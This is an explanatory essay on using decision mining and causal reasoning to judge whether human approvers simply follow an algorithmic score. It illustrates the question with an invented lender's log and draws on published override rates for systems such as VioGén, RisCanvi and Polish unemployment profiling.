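A gap in a decision table can do harm without anyone noticing. According to Trisotech's *DMN Hit Policy Explained*, the DMN standard does not require tables to be complete, though completeness is normally best practice. Vandevelde and colleagues explain that if no row matches, the output is either empty or a default value. If a typing error left a score of 60 out of a lender's table and the default was "refuse", the lender would turn away applicants who scored 60.

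### Mining the diagram as well

The lender's table describes a single decision. To recover a whole DMN model, a program must also discover which values people or software worked out from other values during the process. *Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data* (Goossens, De Smedt and Vanthienen, 2024) reviews the few earlier attempts. One used decision trees to derive DMN models from ordinary event logs, but it could not handle loops or link the model to the process steps. A later algorithm kept decision rules separate from the order of the steps. Goossens and colleagues drew on it for their own algorithm, IODDA, which works on a different kind of log.

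An ordinary log assigns each event to one case, whereas an object-centric log can link an event to several objects, such as a book, its author and a publisher. This could matter to a lender if a guarantor is also a customer who has a separate record and guarantees several other loans. A log with one case per application may lose the guarantor's details or attach them to the wrong loan.

The algorithm first records which step changes which value. A value counts as a possible output of a step if the step changes it for a large enough share of the objects. With the threshold at 20%, for example, a step that changes the status of 10 books qualifies if the log contains 20 books but not if it contains 200. The algorithm then works backwards from each output, looking for values set by earlier steps that correlate with it. It tests whether a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) can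 predict the output from those values. If the prediction is accurate enough, the algorithm treats each of those values as an output and repeats the search. Finally, it merges overlapping models and draws a decision tree for each decision. The analyst can convert each tree to a table.

Goossens and colleagues tested IODDA on two artificial logs because they could find no public object-centric log that recorded decisions. The first contained 800 events from a book publisher. Under its rules, a book's quality rating depended on a reviewer's score and the author's number of earlier books, and the publication decision depended on that rating and the publisher's requirements. IODDA recovered both sets of rules. The second log contained 1,596 events from a company that chose how to ship orders. IODDA recovered the main conditions, including an order-value threshold of about 100. Both logs came from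 programs that applied fixed rules to every case, so the results do not show how well the algorithm would work with 20 approvers who sometimes disagree.

The search for correlated values could also miss the lender's guarantor rule. IODDA measures correlation by mutual information, which is the information gain from the previous section, here calculated for one column across the whole log. Knowing whether the score is at least 60 reduces the entropy of the lender's decisions by 0.69, from an initial 0.87. If 600 applicants have guarantors, as supposed above, knowing whether an applicant has one reduces it by only 0.015, because most of those 600 would have been approved anyway. In the publishing test, IODDA recovered the full diagram with a threshold of 0.1, which here would exclude the guarantor column before it could be tested together with the score. An ordinary tree would find the rule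 easily because it splits on the score first, and among applications below 60, the guarantor column reduces entropy from 0.35 to 0.16. Goossens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overlook a value that matters only in combination with others, and they plan to work on this.

### What an arrow from the score means

In the rules that generated the publisher's log, the reviewer's score affects publication only through the book's quality. IODDA's diagram also includes an incorrect direct arrow from the score to the publication decision, because the two were correlated. With all the thresholds set to 0.3, the diagram contained less information, and raising the correlation threshold to 0.35 removed an arrow from the reviewer's score.

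An arrow from the lender's score to its approvals would have the same weakness. Because of confounding, the algorithm could draw it even if approvers read only the applicant's income and debts. If approvers read only the score, the algorithm might also draw arrows from income and debts to approval. In either case, the arrow from the score means that the score helps to predict the decision, not that a different score would have changed it.

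Goossens and colleagues write that DMN tables are not meant to contain causal rules and that experts need to validate the rules their algorithm extracts. They suggest that an analyst could replace the correlation measure with a causal method, but they did not test one.

### Comparing the table with the official rule

Most lenders have a written credit policy, which an analyst can write as a second table and compare with the mined table row by row. The analyst can also show the policy in the decision requirements diagram, where an arrow called an authority requirement can link a decision to a knowledge source such as a policy document (Red Hat, *DMN decision requirements diagram (DRD) components*). A program cannot recover this arrow if the log contains no reference to the policy, so the analyst has to add it.

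Suppose the policy says to approve any application with a guarantor. The 150 approvals in the guarantor row are still overrides, but the approvers were following the lender's instructions. The 30 refusals in that row agree with the model but break the policy. An analyst who counted overrides as a sign of independent judgement would misclassify both groups. An approver who grants every application with a guarantor may be exercising no more judgement than one who copies the score, although the approvals suggest that the score is not the only fact that matters.

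If the policy doesn't cover guarantors, the mined row may describe an unwritten custom, and the lender has to decide whether to adopt or stop it. The row could also be too broad. The policy might accept guarantors only for scores from 50 to 59, and the tree might omit the lower limit if few applicants with guarantors had scored below 50. The analyst should check those few applications individually before concluding that approvers had ignored the limit.

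A rule can also be missing from the mined table because the log contains no cases that would reveal it. In the shipping test, order value was quantity multiplied by price, but IODDA found only the quantity because the log contained only one product, at one price. Similarly, if the lender's web form rejects anyone under 18, every application that reaches an approver comes from an adult, so no program could learn an age limit from the approvers' decisions. The limit's absence from the table would not be evidence that approvers ignore it.

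Some policies do not mention the score. If the lender's policy sets a ceiling on debt relative to income, and the scoring model also penalises debt, the mined table may contain a row for the score and none for the ceiling. The analyst can apply the policy to each application in the log and see where its result differs from the model's. If the two agree on 9,500 of 10,000 applications, only the approvers' decisions on the other 500 can help show whether they followed the policy or the score.

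## How well does the score alone predict what approvers decide?

The score-only model correctly predicts 97% of the approvers' decisions on the lender's 10,000 applications. Always guessing "approve" would be right 71% of the time, so an analyst can interpret the 97% only by comparing it with other models' accuracy on the same decisions. The test therefore compares models that differ only in the columns they may use.

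### Five models of the same decisions

The analyst trains each model on some of the cases and tests it on the others, because a model with many columns can memorise the cases it has seen. Park and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the cases into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. They compared several algorithms on the same columns to find out which predicted best, whereas this test keeps the algorithm the same and changes the columns. All applications from the same customer should go into the same part, because otherwise a model could do well simply by recognising the customer.

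The table below reports accuracy, which is the share of decisions that a model's best guess gets right, and log loss, which also accounts for the model's confidence. Log loss is the average of −log₂ p over all decisions, where p is the probability the model gave to the decision the approver actually made, so lower is better. If a model puts the chance of approval at 90%, its log loss for that decision is 0.15 if the approver approves and 3.32 if the approver refuses.

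| Columns the model may use | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (overall approval rate) | 71% | 0.869 |
| Score | 97% | 0.182 |
| Case facts without the score | 96% | 0.210 |
| Score and case facts | 98.2% | 0.124 |
| Score, case facts and approver | 98.2% | 0.106 |

The first two rows follow from the lender's totals and use only which side of the cut-off the score falls on. The third row is an assumption. The fourth is based on the assumption that the guarantor exception is the only thing the case facts add to the score. The last is based on the assumption that approver 12 refuses 60 of 350 applications above the cut-off and the other 19 approvers together refuse 40 of 6,650. These figures describe all 10,000 applications, and the larger models would do slightly worse on held-out cases.

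Adding the score to an empty model cuts log loss from 0.869 to 0.182, so the score predicts decisions very well. Adding the case facts cuts it by another 32%, to 0.124, so some recorded facts are associated with the decision even among applicants on the same side of the cut-off. If the second improvement were close to zero, the recorded facts would add almost no predictive information to the score. Approvers who copied the score would produce that near-zero improvement, but so would approvers with other habits.

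The third row is a reason for caution about the second. A model that doesn't use the score is right 96% of the time, because the facts that produce a high score also tend to accompany approval. Human decisions are often easy to predict from a few facts even when no algorithm is involved. *Man and machine* describes an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001) on bail decisions, in which a simple rule using two factors gave the best fit for 75.5% of participants. Dhami later found the same pattern in observational data from two British courts.

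The improvement from adding the score to the case facts, here from 0.210 to 0.124, is harder to interpret. If the log contains everything the scoring model used, a good enough learning algorithm could work out the score from the facts. Adding the score would then improve nothing, even if every approver copied it. An improvement means either that the algorithm could not reconstruct the score exactly or that the scoring model used data missing from the log, such as a credit bureau's file. The improvement is weak evidence that approvers follow the score, because they may have read the same file.

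Adding the approver's identity reduces log loss by about 14%. If the lender assigns applications at random, each approver receives a similar mix of cases, so the reduction reflects differences between approvers. But if, for example, approver 12 specialises in self-employed applicants and the log doesn't record employment type, the approver's identity may instead indicate the type of applicant.

### Accuracy, kappa and uncertainty

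Accuracy is the same in the last two rows of the table, although approver 12 refuses 17% of applications above the cut-off and the others refuse 0.6%. Approval is still the more likely outcome for approver 12, so the model still predicts it. Adding a column changes accuracy only if it moves the predicted probability of approval across 50% for some group of cases. Log loss is sensitive to any change in the probabilities, and in a log where one outcome dominates within each score band, most of the interesting changes happen well away from 50%.

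The same weakness appears in crime prediction. *Man and machine* points out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. Park and colleagues measured their models by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted approvals that are correct with the share of actual approvals that the model finds. An F1 score still needs a baseline, because always guessing "approve" at the invented lender has an F1 score of 0.83 for approvals, against 0.98 for the score-only model.

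Log loss becomes infinite if even one held-out case has an outcome to which the decision tree gave zero probability. A branch with 40 approvals and no refusals, for example, gives refusal a probability of zero. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal to every branch, which makes the probability of approval in this branch 41/42.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for matches that would occur by chance. The model recommends approval in 70% of cases and the approvers grant 71%. If the two were unrelated, they would still agree in

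0.70 × 0.71 + 0.30 × 0.29 = 0.584

of cases. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the approvers actually cover:

κ = (0.97 − 0.584) ÷ (1 − 0.584) ≈ 0.93.

This kappa is high, so approvers and the model agree more often than they would just because both approve most applicants. But it doesn't show that approvers follow the score, since two good doctors who examine the same patients separately can also have a high kappa.

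Mutual information, which is the same as the information gain of a split, is the drop from 0.869 to 0.182 in the first two rows of the table. The recommendation removes about 79% of the uncertainty about the decision. Unlike the 97% agreement rate, which is calculated from the same four numbers, this figure does not count the 71% of decisions that anyone could have guessed by always choosing the more common one.

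A single agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the overrides. With override rates of 1.4% above the cut-off and 6.7% below it, approvers are nearly five times as likely to accept an applicant the model would reject as to reject one it would accept. If half the applicants scored below 60 instead of 30%, the same behaviour would produce an overall override rate of about 4% instead of 3%. Comparisons between two branches of the lender, or between two years at the same branch, should therefore use override rates within score bands.

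### A step at the cut-off or a gradual rise

The score-only model has so far used only two groups, scores above 60 and scores below 60. The two patterns in the next table produce the same totals and the same 97% accuracy.

| Score | Applications | Approved, step | Approved, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 2,400 | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 55–59 | 600 | 6.7% | 25% |
| 60–64 | 800 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 65 or more | 6,200 | 98.6% | 99.7% |

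In the step pattern, approvers treat a score of 59 like a score of 20, and a score of 60 like a score of 95. They appear to respond only to the recommendation. In the gradual pattern, they override more often when the score is near the cut-off, where the model's recommendation is least secure. Using all four bands makes no difference for the step pattern. For the gradual pattern, it lowers the log loss from 0.182 to 0.141, so the score removes 84% of the uncertainty instead of 79%.

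Bands of five points are too wide to show whether the approval rate jumps at a single score, because a smooth but steep curve could also rise from 25% to 90%. The analyst should plot the approval rate for each score. Applicants at 59 and 60 are presumably very similar, so if approvers accept 30% of the first group and 85% of the second, the applicants' circumstances are unlikely to explain the jump. The most likely cause is the recommendation on the screen, but a written policy might use the same number, or the software might require a supervisor's signature for approvals below it.

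Approval could rise smoothly with the score whether or not approvers follow it. They might give the score more weight the further it is from 60, which would still be following it. They might also judge the applicants for themselves and approve the stronger ones, who tend to have higher scores. The university experiment by Lee and colleagues found such a rise alongside a score effect close to zero.

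### Decision times and written reasons

Timestamps can narrow down what an approver had the chance to read. Park and colleagues' software automatically adds two timing columns, the time since the case began and the time since the previous event, but both can include time when nobody was reading the file. Application 4071 was scored at 09:03 and approved at 11:40, and it may have spent most of those 157 minutes in a queue. An analyst needs to measure from when the approver opens the file, so the lender's software has to log that event.

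Suppose it does, and suppose a file takes at least two minutes to read. An approver who decides 15 seconds after opening the file can have used only what the first screen displays, unless they had seen the file before. If the only information about the applicant on that screen is the score, the short time is strong evidence that the approver relied on it. If the screen also lists income and debts, a quick look may have been enough for an easy case.

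Overrides usually take longer than agreements, but this may be only because the software prompts approvers to explain them in writing. Comparing agreements with each other is more informative. An approver who weighs the evidence would probably take longer over an applicant with a score of 61 than over one with 95. If both take 15 seconds, the approver is either copying the model's decision or finding borderline cases as easy as clear ones.

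A long decision time doesn't prove independent judgement either, especially if people spend it collecting the information that the algorithm needs. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a 2016 case near Seville. Police interviewed Stefany González Escarraman for about five hours before VioGén, Spain's risk assessment software for domestic violence, rated her risk of further abuse as negligible. The total time would make this look like a careful assessment, but it would not show how long anyone spent considering the software's rating.

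Written reasons add some evidence if they vary. If 2,600 of the lender's 2,900 refusals include the sentence "Score below required level", the approvers are at least giving the score as their reason. But they may have picked that sentence from a menu approved by the legal department, so the analyst should first check whether they could write anything else. The analyst can then compare applications with similar scores to see whether the reasons mention facts specific to each applicant.

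A decision that cites a score shows that the score was available, but not that it was decisive. When González Escarraman asked for a restraining order, the judge refused, citing both the VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. The husband killed her about a month later. We can't tell from the stated reasons whether the judge would have refused based on the lack of a criminal record alone. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found more than 200 court rulings from 2024 that cite a risk table used for prisoners. The table therefore reaches the courts regularly, but we can't calculate how often rulings cite it without knowing the total number of such rulings, and the citations alone don't show whether it affected the outcomes.

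Detailed reasons may be just as unreliable. *Man and machine* reports Beebe's (2006) study of American trademark cases, in which federal courts claimed to apply tests with up to thirteen factors but appeared to use only two. In an older study of bail, judges claimed to consider many aspects of a case but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. An approver might likewise mention an applicant's job, savings and family in every decision and still approve whatever the model recommends.

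### Testing whether other facts matter

The comparison between the score-only model and the model with case facts has a formal version, a test of conditional independence. The hypothesis is that once the score is known, the other recorded facts make no difference to the chance of approval:

P(approval | score, facts) = P(approval | score).

At the lender, the guarantor exception makes this plainly false below the cut-off. The analyst can test a less obvious fact, such as employment, by shuffling its column. A program randomly exchanges the employment entries among applications with the same score, retrains the model with the shuffled column and records how much the model reduces log loss compared with using the score alone. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. A shuffled column can help only by chance, so if the real one reduces log loss more than 990 of the shuffled ones do, chance is an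 unlikely explanation.

The program must shuffle only among applications with nearly the same score. If it shuffles among all applications below 60, employment can appear to matter even when approvers look only at the score. In the gradual pattern above, approvers grant 25% of applications scoring between 55 and 59 but only 2.1% of those scoring lower. If employed applicants mostly score in the high fifties, they will be approved more often because of their scores, and the test will wrongly attribute the difference to employment.

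A genuine failure of the test means that approvers use something besides the score, or something correlated with a recorded fact, but it doesn't show that their oversight is sound. For example, according to *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when American judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. These departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

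Decisions can pass the test even when approvers rely on more than the score. Suppose the lender's approvers telephone every applicant's employer before deciding. Among applicants above the cut-off, the employer fails to confirm the stated salary in 1.4% of cases, and the approver refuses them. If the log doesn't record the calls and the false statements are unrelated to any recorded fact, these refusals will look random. The case facts will then add nothing to the score's predictions, and the decisions will pass the test, although every approval above the cut-off depended on a call.

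Angelova and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they studied 62 American judges. According to *Man and machine*, they had to collect extra information from case reports, including homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. With these additions, their model predicted some judges better and others worse. Tests on the original columns alone could not have shown whether judges were using this information.

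A small log can also pass the test because it contains too few overrides to show a pattern. The analyst should therefore report whether the test found an effect and how large an effect it could have missed.

### Published override rates

Public bodies sometimes cite an override rate as evidence about human control of an algorithm. Poland's profiling program placed unemployed people in one of three profiles that determined the help they could receive, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports how often clerks changed the result. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend or break the rules. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* and an El País report by Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, quote the same official on it. VioGén is a third European example, and the American trial of the Public Safety Assessment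 is a useful comparison.

| System | Published figure | Date | Number of decisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Clerks overrode just under 1% | "Early statistics", after 2014 | Not given | AlgorithmWatch |
| RisCanvi | Result matched in 95% of cases "if not more" | 2021 | Not given | AlgorithmWatch |
| RisCanvi | Staff changed 1% | July 2021 | Not given | Pascual |
| VioGén | Police accepted about 95% | August 2024 | Not given | The Star |
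| Public Safety Assessment | Judges matched 70% | Trial papers from 2023 and 2025 | Part of a sample of 1,891 | *Man and machine* |

None of the European figures includes the number of decisions it is based on or separate rates for each risk level. They are closer to officials' estimates than to measurements that others could check.

The Polish figure of 99% agreement needs a baseline. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives the shares of the three profiles as 2%, 65% and 33%, so always guessing the middle one would be right 65% of the time. If those shares held for both the computer's choices and the clerks', 99% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.98. AlgorithmWatch points to pressures behind the agreement like those the EDPS described, chiefly a lack of time and a fear of supervisors. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless for their daily work.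 Clerks in those offices seem unlikely to have independently reached the computer's answer 99 times out of 100.

However, some clerks may have influenced the result without overriding it. Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, but others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. The program calculated the profile from interview answers that clerks recorded, such as which of 22 possible obstacles to finding work applied. If a clerk chose an answer to get a particular profile and then accepted the result, the log would show agreement even though the clerk had determined the profile.

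RisCanvi's two figures are hard to reconcile. Jordi Camps, the Catalan official responsible for prisoner rehabilitation, told AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm's result matched the one chosen by the staff who validate it in "95%, if not more" of cases. Pascual quotes him as saying that staff modify the assessment in only 1%. Both could be true, but the difference between one change in 20 and one in 100 matters. Camps might have been counting prisoners in one case and individual risk estimates in the other. RisCanvi estimates five separate risks for each prisoner, so if staff changed 1% of the estimates, up to 5% of prisoners could have at least one change. Neither article gives enough detail to check this.

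Combining easy and difficult cases also makes staff look more compliant than they are on the difficult ones. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) examines data on 2,514 people released from Catalan prisons in 2016. RisCanvi rated 72.8% of them as a low risk for violent reoffending, 16.7% as medium and 10.5% as high. But 807 had only the short screening version, which sends anyone who appears high-risk to the full assessment, so all 807 were automatically low-risk. If staff never changed a screening result, an override rate of 5% across the whole group would be 7.4% among the 1,707 people who had the full assessment.

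VioGén's 95% has a different limitation. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues state that officers can raise the software's risk level but cannot lower it. An officer who thinks the level is too high must therefore accept it, and no override is possible at the highest level. A fair override rate would exclude cases the software placed at that level and would be reported as a rate of upward changes only.

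Even a low rate of upward changes can account for a large share of the cases at higher risk levels. The Star reports that 83% of VioGén's 92,000 active cases were classified as little risk, leaving 17% at higher levels. If the 5% of changed results came from these same cases, and each change moved a woman from the first group to the second, officers' decisions would account for 5 of those 17 percentage points, or nearly 30% of the women at higher levels. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the levels before and after each change. Some of the changes might also have been automatic. Martínez Garay explains that a version of the form introduced in 2019 automatically raises a low result to medium or high if a separate scale detects a high risk of homicide. A log that records only the final level would not distinguish these increases from those made by officers.

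As in Poland, the person who accepts the VioGén result also supplies the answers. Two police officers told Martínez Garay's team that practically every item on the form requires some judgement, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated, so an officer's opinion can affect the score before the software displays it. The 95% agreement figure doesn't show whether the software influenced the officer, the officer influenced the software, or both relied on the same account from the victim. It also describes an older version of the system. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) introduced a new protocol in January 2025, and the ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) describes that protocol as still in force that October.

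Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The Star, suggests that people should state their own decision before seeing the algorithm's. This would make such figures more useful because the log would then include approvers' initial judgements, which it now lacks.

The American trial's 70% agreement rate alone does not show an algorithm's influence any better than the European figures do. The trial does add a comparison group of decisions that judges made without the assessment, but it did not vary the score shown for the same defendant, so it does not directly measure the score's effect.

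## Why can a score predict decisions it did not cause?

Suppose the lender has two offices, each with 20 approvers and 10,000 applications, and both produce exactly the table used so far, with its 300 overrides.

### Two offices with the same table

In the copying office, approvers look at the scoring model's recommendation and click the matching button. Their 300 overrides are slips unrelated to the applicant. In the blind office, the model runs in the background and approvers never see its output. They read about each applicant's income, debts and employment, the same facts the model uses, and weigh them much as the model does. Their 300 overrides are lapses of attention.

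If the lender reverses every recommendation but leaves the applications unchanged, the copying office's approval rate falls from 98.6% to 6.7% for applicants who scored 60 or more, and rises from 6.7% to 98.6% for the others. The recommendation therefore changes the approval rate there by about 92 percentage points. The blind office's approval rates stay the same because nobody there sees the recommendation.

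A causal diagram makes the difference clear. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

Copying office: case facts → score → decision

Blind office: score ← case facts → decision

An office where approvers follow the score and one where they decide from the file without seeing the score can produce identical logs. Decision mining would then produce the same tree, accuracy, kappa and log loss for both, and adding more applications would not distinguish them. A field recording what each approver's screen displayed would identify the office where the score was hidden. But approvers usually see both the score and the file, so both may influence their decisions.

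Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, offer a model of such mixed cases. Each judge has a default decision, the one they would make without the algorithm. If the recommendation matches the default, the judge simply makes that decision. If it does not, the judge gives way with probability J, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness. If d is the share of cases in which the default matches the recommendation, and J is the same in every case, then

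agreement rate = d + (1 − d) × J.

Many combinations of d and J give the lender's 97%.

| Defaults that match the recommendation (d) | Responsiveness (J) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0% | 97% |
| 95% | 40% | 97% |
| 90% | 70% | 97% |
| 80% | 85% | 97% |

In this model, J is also the score effect of changing the recommendation from refuse to approve, because in every case exactly one of the two recommendations conflicts with the default. Raji and Liu point out that responsiveness is a lower bound on the agreement rate, so an agreement rate of 97% shows only that J is at most 97%. The model leaves out approvers who react against a recommendation they would otherwise have agreed with.

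Approvers may follow the model without trusting it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) considers people who face personal consequences, such as an audit, for mistakes they make against an algorithm's advice. If refusing a good borrower causes an approver 1 unit of trouble and approving a bad one causes 4, the approver should approve when the risk of default is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If approving a bad loan against the model's advice causes another 5 units, the limit for applicants the model would refuse drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. An approver who puts the risk at 15% will now refuse, even if the recommendation has not changed that estimate. In the log, this refusal looks the same as one by an approver who already thought the risk was too high.

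### Experts were predictable before they had scores

Psychologists found long ago that a formula can often predict the decisions of people who read whole files, so the blind office is less contrived than it may seem.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists used each patient's results on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and no algorithm gave them an overall score. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation, which multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The correlation between the equation's predictions and the psychologist's ratings was typically 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings, it was 0.89. The psychologists believed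 that this diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scales.

These correlations must be converted to agreement rates before they can be compared with the lender's 97%. If the ratings followed a bell curve and a clinic had divided the patients into halves by rating, a correlation of 0.77 would correspond to about 78% agreement with the psychologist on which half a patient belonged in, and 0.89 to about 85%. Both figures are well below 97%. Goldberg's results therefore show that experts can be quite predictable without a displayed score, but not that 97% is ordinary.

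Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later the American vice-president, who suggested using linear models to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind". But Dawes calls such models "paramorphic", another psychologist's term for an equation that simulates a judge's answers without describing how the judge thinks. A score-only model of an approver is also paramorphic, and it may reproduce nearly every decision of someone who has never seen the score.

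Dawes also describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and linear models of the officers were right about 72%. These figures compare the officers and the models with what happened to the firms, so they don't show how closely the models matched the officers. An officer who is right about 74% of firms and a model that is right about 72% could agree on anywhere from 46% to 98% of them.

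Shared facts are therefore a serious rival to copying as an explanation of the lender's table. One check is to look for applications in which the model and the approver had different facts. Suppose a faulty import gave the model a monthly income of €2,000 for some applicants whose payslips in the file show €5,000. The error lowers the score but leaves the payslip alone:

import error → score ← true income → decision

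If approvers grant these applications as often as those of other applicants who earn €5,000, they are probably judging from the payslips. If they refuse them as often as they refuse other low-scoring applications, they are probably following the score. The check works only if the errors are unrelated to anything else that matters to approvers. It would mislead if, for example, the import failed mostly for self-employed applicants, whom approvers treat more strictly anyway.

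### Scores trained on the approvers' own decisions

Dawes describes a practice called bootstrapping, in which a researcher builds a linear model of an expert's past judgements and then uses it in place of the expert. If a lender instead displays the model's output to the same expert as a score, the two will tend to agree from the first day:

score ← past decisions ← approver's habits → new decision

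The university in the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues used scores trained on its own admissions decisions from the previous two years. If officers kept deciding as they had before, admissions should rise with the score.

Software may even be designed to reproduce the staff's choices. St George's Hospital Medical School used a program to automate part of its admissions from 1982 to 1986, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43*. A member of staff had developed it to reduce the work of choosing candidates for interview, and the school also hoped it would remove inconsistencies in how staff selected them, according to a report reproduced by the database. The program unfairly discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. The more closely such a program imitates staff, the less their agreement with it reveals about its influence on them, and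 agreement doesn't show that either the program or the staff are fair.

The problem is milder if the lender trains its model on repayments instead of approvals, but it remains because the lender has repayment records only for people whom approvers accepted.

To check for this problem, the analyst can run the scoring model on applications that approvers decided before the lender displayed any score, leaving out those used in training. Suppose the model matches 96% of those decisions, compared with 97% once approvers could see the score. If the applicants and the approvers' own standards stayed the same, Raji and Liu's model gives 0.97 = 0.96 + 0.04 × J, so J is 25%. Approvers would be following the score in a quarter of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. This raises agreement by only one point because those disagreements make up only 4% of all cases.

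### Policies, routing and late scores

A written policy can fix both the score and the decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and its programmers have also capped the score of such applicants at 30. Approvers who apply the policy will always agree with the model on these cases:

score ← policy → decision

The analyst can first set aside every application for which the policy dictates the answer. If there are 2,000 of them and none was an override, all 300 overrides fall among the other 8,000, and agreement there is 96.25% instead of 97%. The change is larger below the cut-off, where 200 of the remaining 1,000 applications are overrides, a rate of 20% instead of 6.7%. The analyst can also use policy changes. If the lender lowers the debt limit to 35% in March but does not update the model until May, the analyst can check whether approvers followed the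 policy or the model in the meantime by looking at their decisions on applicants with debts between 35% and 40% of income.

The score does cause the decision when the policy itself uses it, as in a rule to refuse anyone who scores below 60. Approvers who obey that rule are following the score under the definition used here, even if they have no opinion of the model.

Routing can create agreement between scores and decisions that would not otherwise exist. Suppose approvers never see the score and decide only by whether an applicant's documents are complete. At every score, 80% of applicants have complete documents.

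| Model's recommendation | Documents complete | Documents incomplete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 5,600 | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| Refuse | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |

Across all 10,000 applications, the approvers would match the model in 5,600 + 600 = 6,200 cases, the number expected by chance. But suppose the lender sends only these 6,200 applications to ordinary approvers and passes the conflicting 3,800 to a specialist team. The ordinary approvers' log would then show 100% agreement, even though the score had no effect on their decisions.

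score → routing ← documents → decision

Selection bias can make the score predict approvers' decisions even without a single common cause, because the lender has filtered out the cases in which the score and the documents pointed in different directions. The analyst should ask for the applications that never reached an approver and the rule used to route them. In the admissions experiment, by contrast, the university did not use the score alone to route any applicant.

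The arrow can also point backwards. Many lenders recalculate scores every month, and a log exported at the end of the year may contain only the latest value. An approved borrower who makes several payments on time will have a better score by then, and a refused applicant who borrows elsewhere on worse terms may have a lower one:

decision → later events → latest score

Approver 7 overrode the model by granting application 4072 when it scored 57. If the score has since risen to 68, the export shows agreement. Suppose later updates raise the scores of 100 of the 200 approved applications below the cut-off to 60 or more, and lower the scores of 50 of the 100 refused applications above it to less than 60. The lender's overrides then fall from 300 to 150 and the agreement rate rises to 98.5%, although no approver has changed a decision.

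An approver may also enter the score by hand after deciding, or change an applicant's income until the software produces a score that fits the decision. The analyst should keep every version of the score with the time the software calculated it, and use the last version displayed before the decision. If the latest version predicts decisions much better than that one, some of the apparent agreement arose after the decisions. The analyst should also check for edits to the inputs shortly before an approval, because the approver may have decided before the software calculated the new score, even though the log records the score first.

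### When strong influence leaves little trace

Close agreement between scores and decisions can lead an analyst to overestimate a model's influence. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a model has little influence because the logged score predicts decisions poorly, even though the model determines most of them.

Suppose the approver's screen lists the model's reasons next to the score, and approvers refuse every application with the reason "recent missed payment". The model gives this reason for 20% of applicants above the cut-off, who make up 70% of the total, and for 60% of those below it. The score-only model would predict 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 60% = 74% of decisions correctly. Always guessing "approve" would be right 68% of the time, so the score appears to matter little, even though the software's output determined every decision. Strictly, these approvers do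 not follow the score, since changing it alone would not change their decisions, but an organisation that wanted independent human judgement would still have reason for concern.

The log may also hold the wrong score. Lenders replace their models, and the database may store the old model's score while the screen shows the new one's. Even similar models can disagree often. In the admissions experiment, two models that differed only in the years of data they were trained on gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. If the lender's old and new models make the same recommendation in 85% of cases, approvers who always follow the new model will agree with the logged one only 85% of the time.

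Differences between approvers can blur the pattern in the same way. If half of them approve at 50 or more and the other half at 70 or more, using only the score, then the score determines every decision. But a score-only model of the combined log will make many mistakes between 50 and 69. Adding the approver's identity would reveal the two cut-offs. To account for explanations and model versions, the analyst needs a stored copy of what each screen displayed, because analysis can't recover reasons that are missing from the log.

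### Why adjusting for the case facts can fail

The usual remedy for confounding is to compare like with like. The analyst groups applications with the same facts x, subtracts the approval rate at a low score from the rate at a high score within each group, and averages the results:

adjusted difference = Σ P(x) × [P(approval | high score, x) − P(approval | low score, x)].

Qafari and van der Aalst (2021), in *Case Level Counterfactual Reasoning in Process Mining*, warn that correlations in event logs do not necessarily reveal causes. They recommend structural equation models, which express each value as a function of its causes. Dasht Bozorgi, Teinemaa and colleagues (2020), in *Process Mining Meets Causal Machine Learning*, first mined a loan log for actions that tend to accompany a desired outcome. Because these patterns are correlations, they then used uplift trees to look for groups of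 cases where an action has a large effect after adjustment for confounders. Jandaghi Alaee (2024), in *Data-Driven Causal Decision Support for Business Process Management*, criticizes existing methods for explaining decisions in process data for ignoring potential confounders.

Adjusting for the facts is a problem at the lender because the model calculates the score from those facts, so two applicants with identical facts have identical scores. Every group therefore contains only high scores or only low scores, and one of the two approval rates in the formula is undefined.

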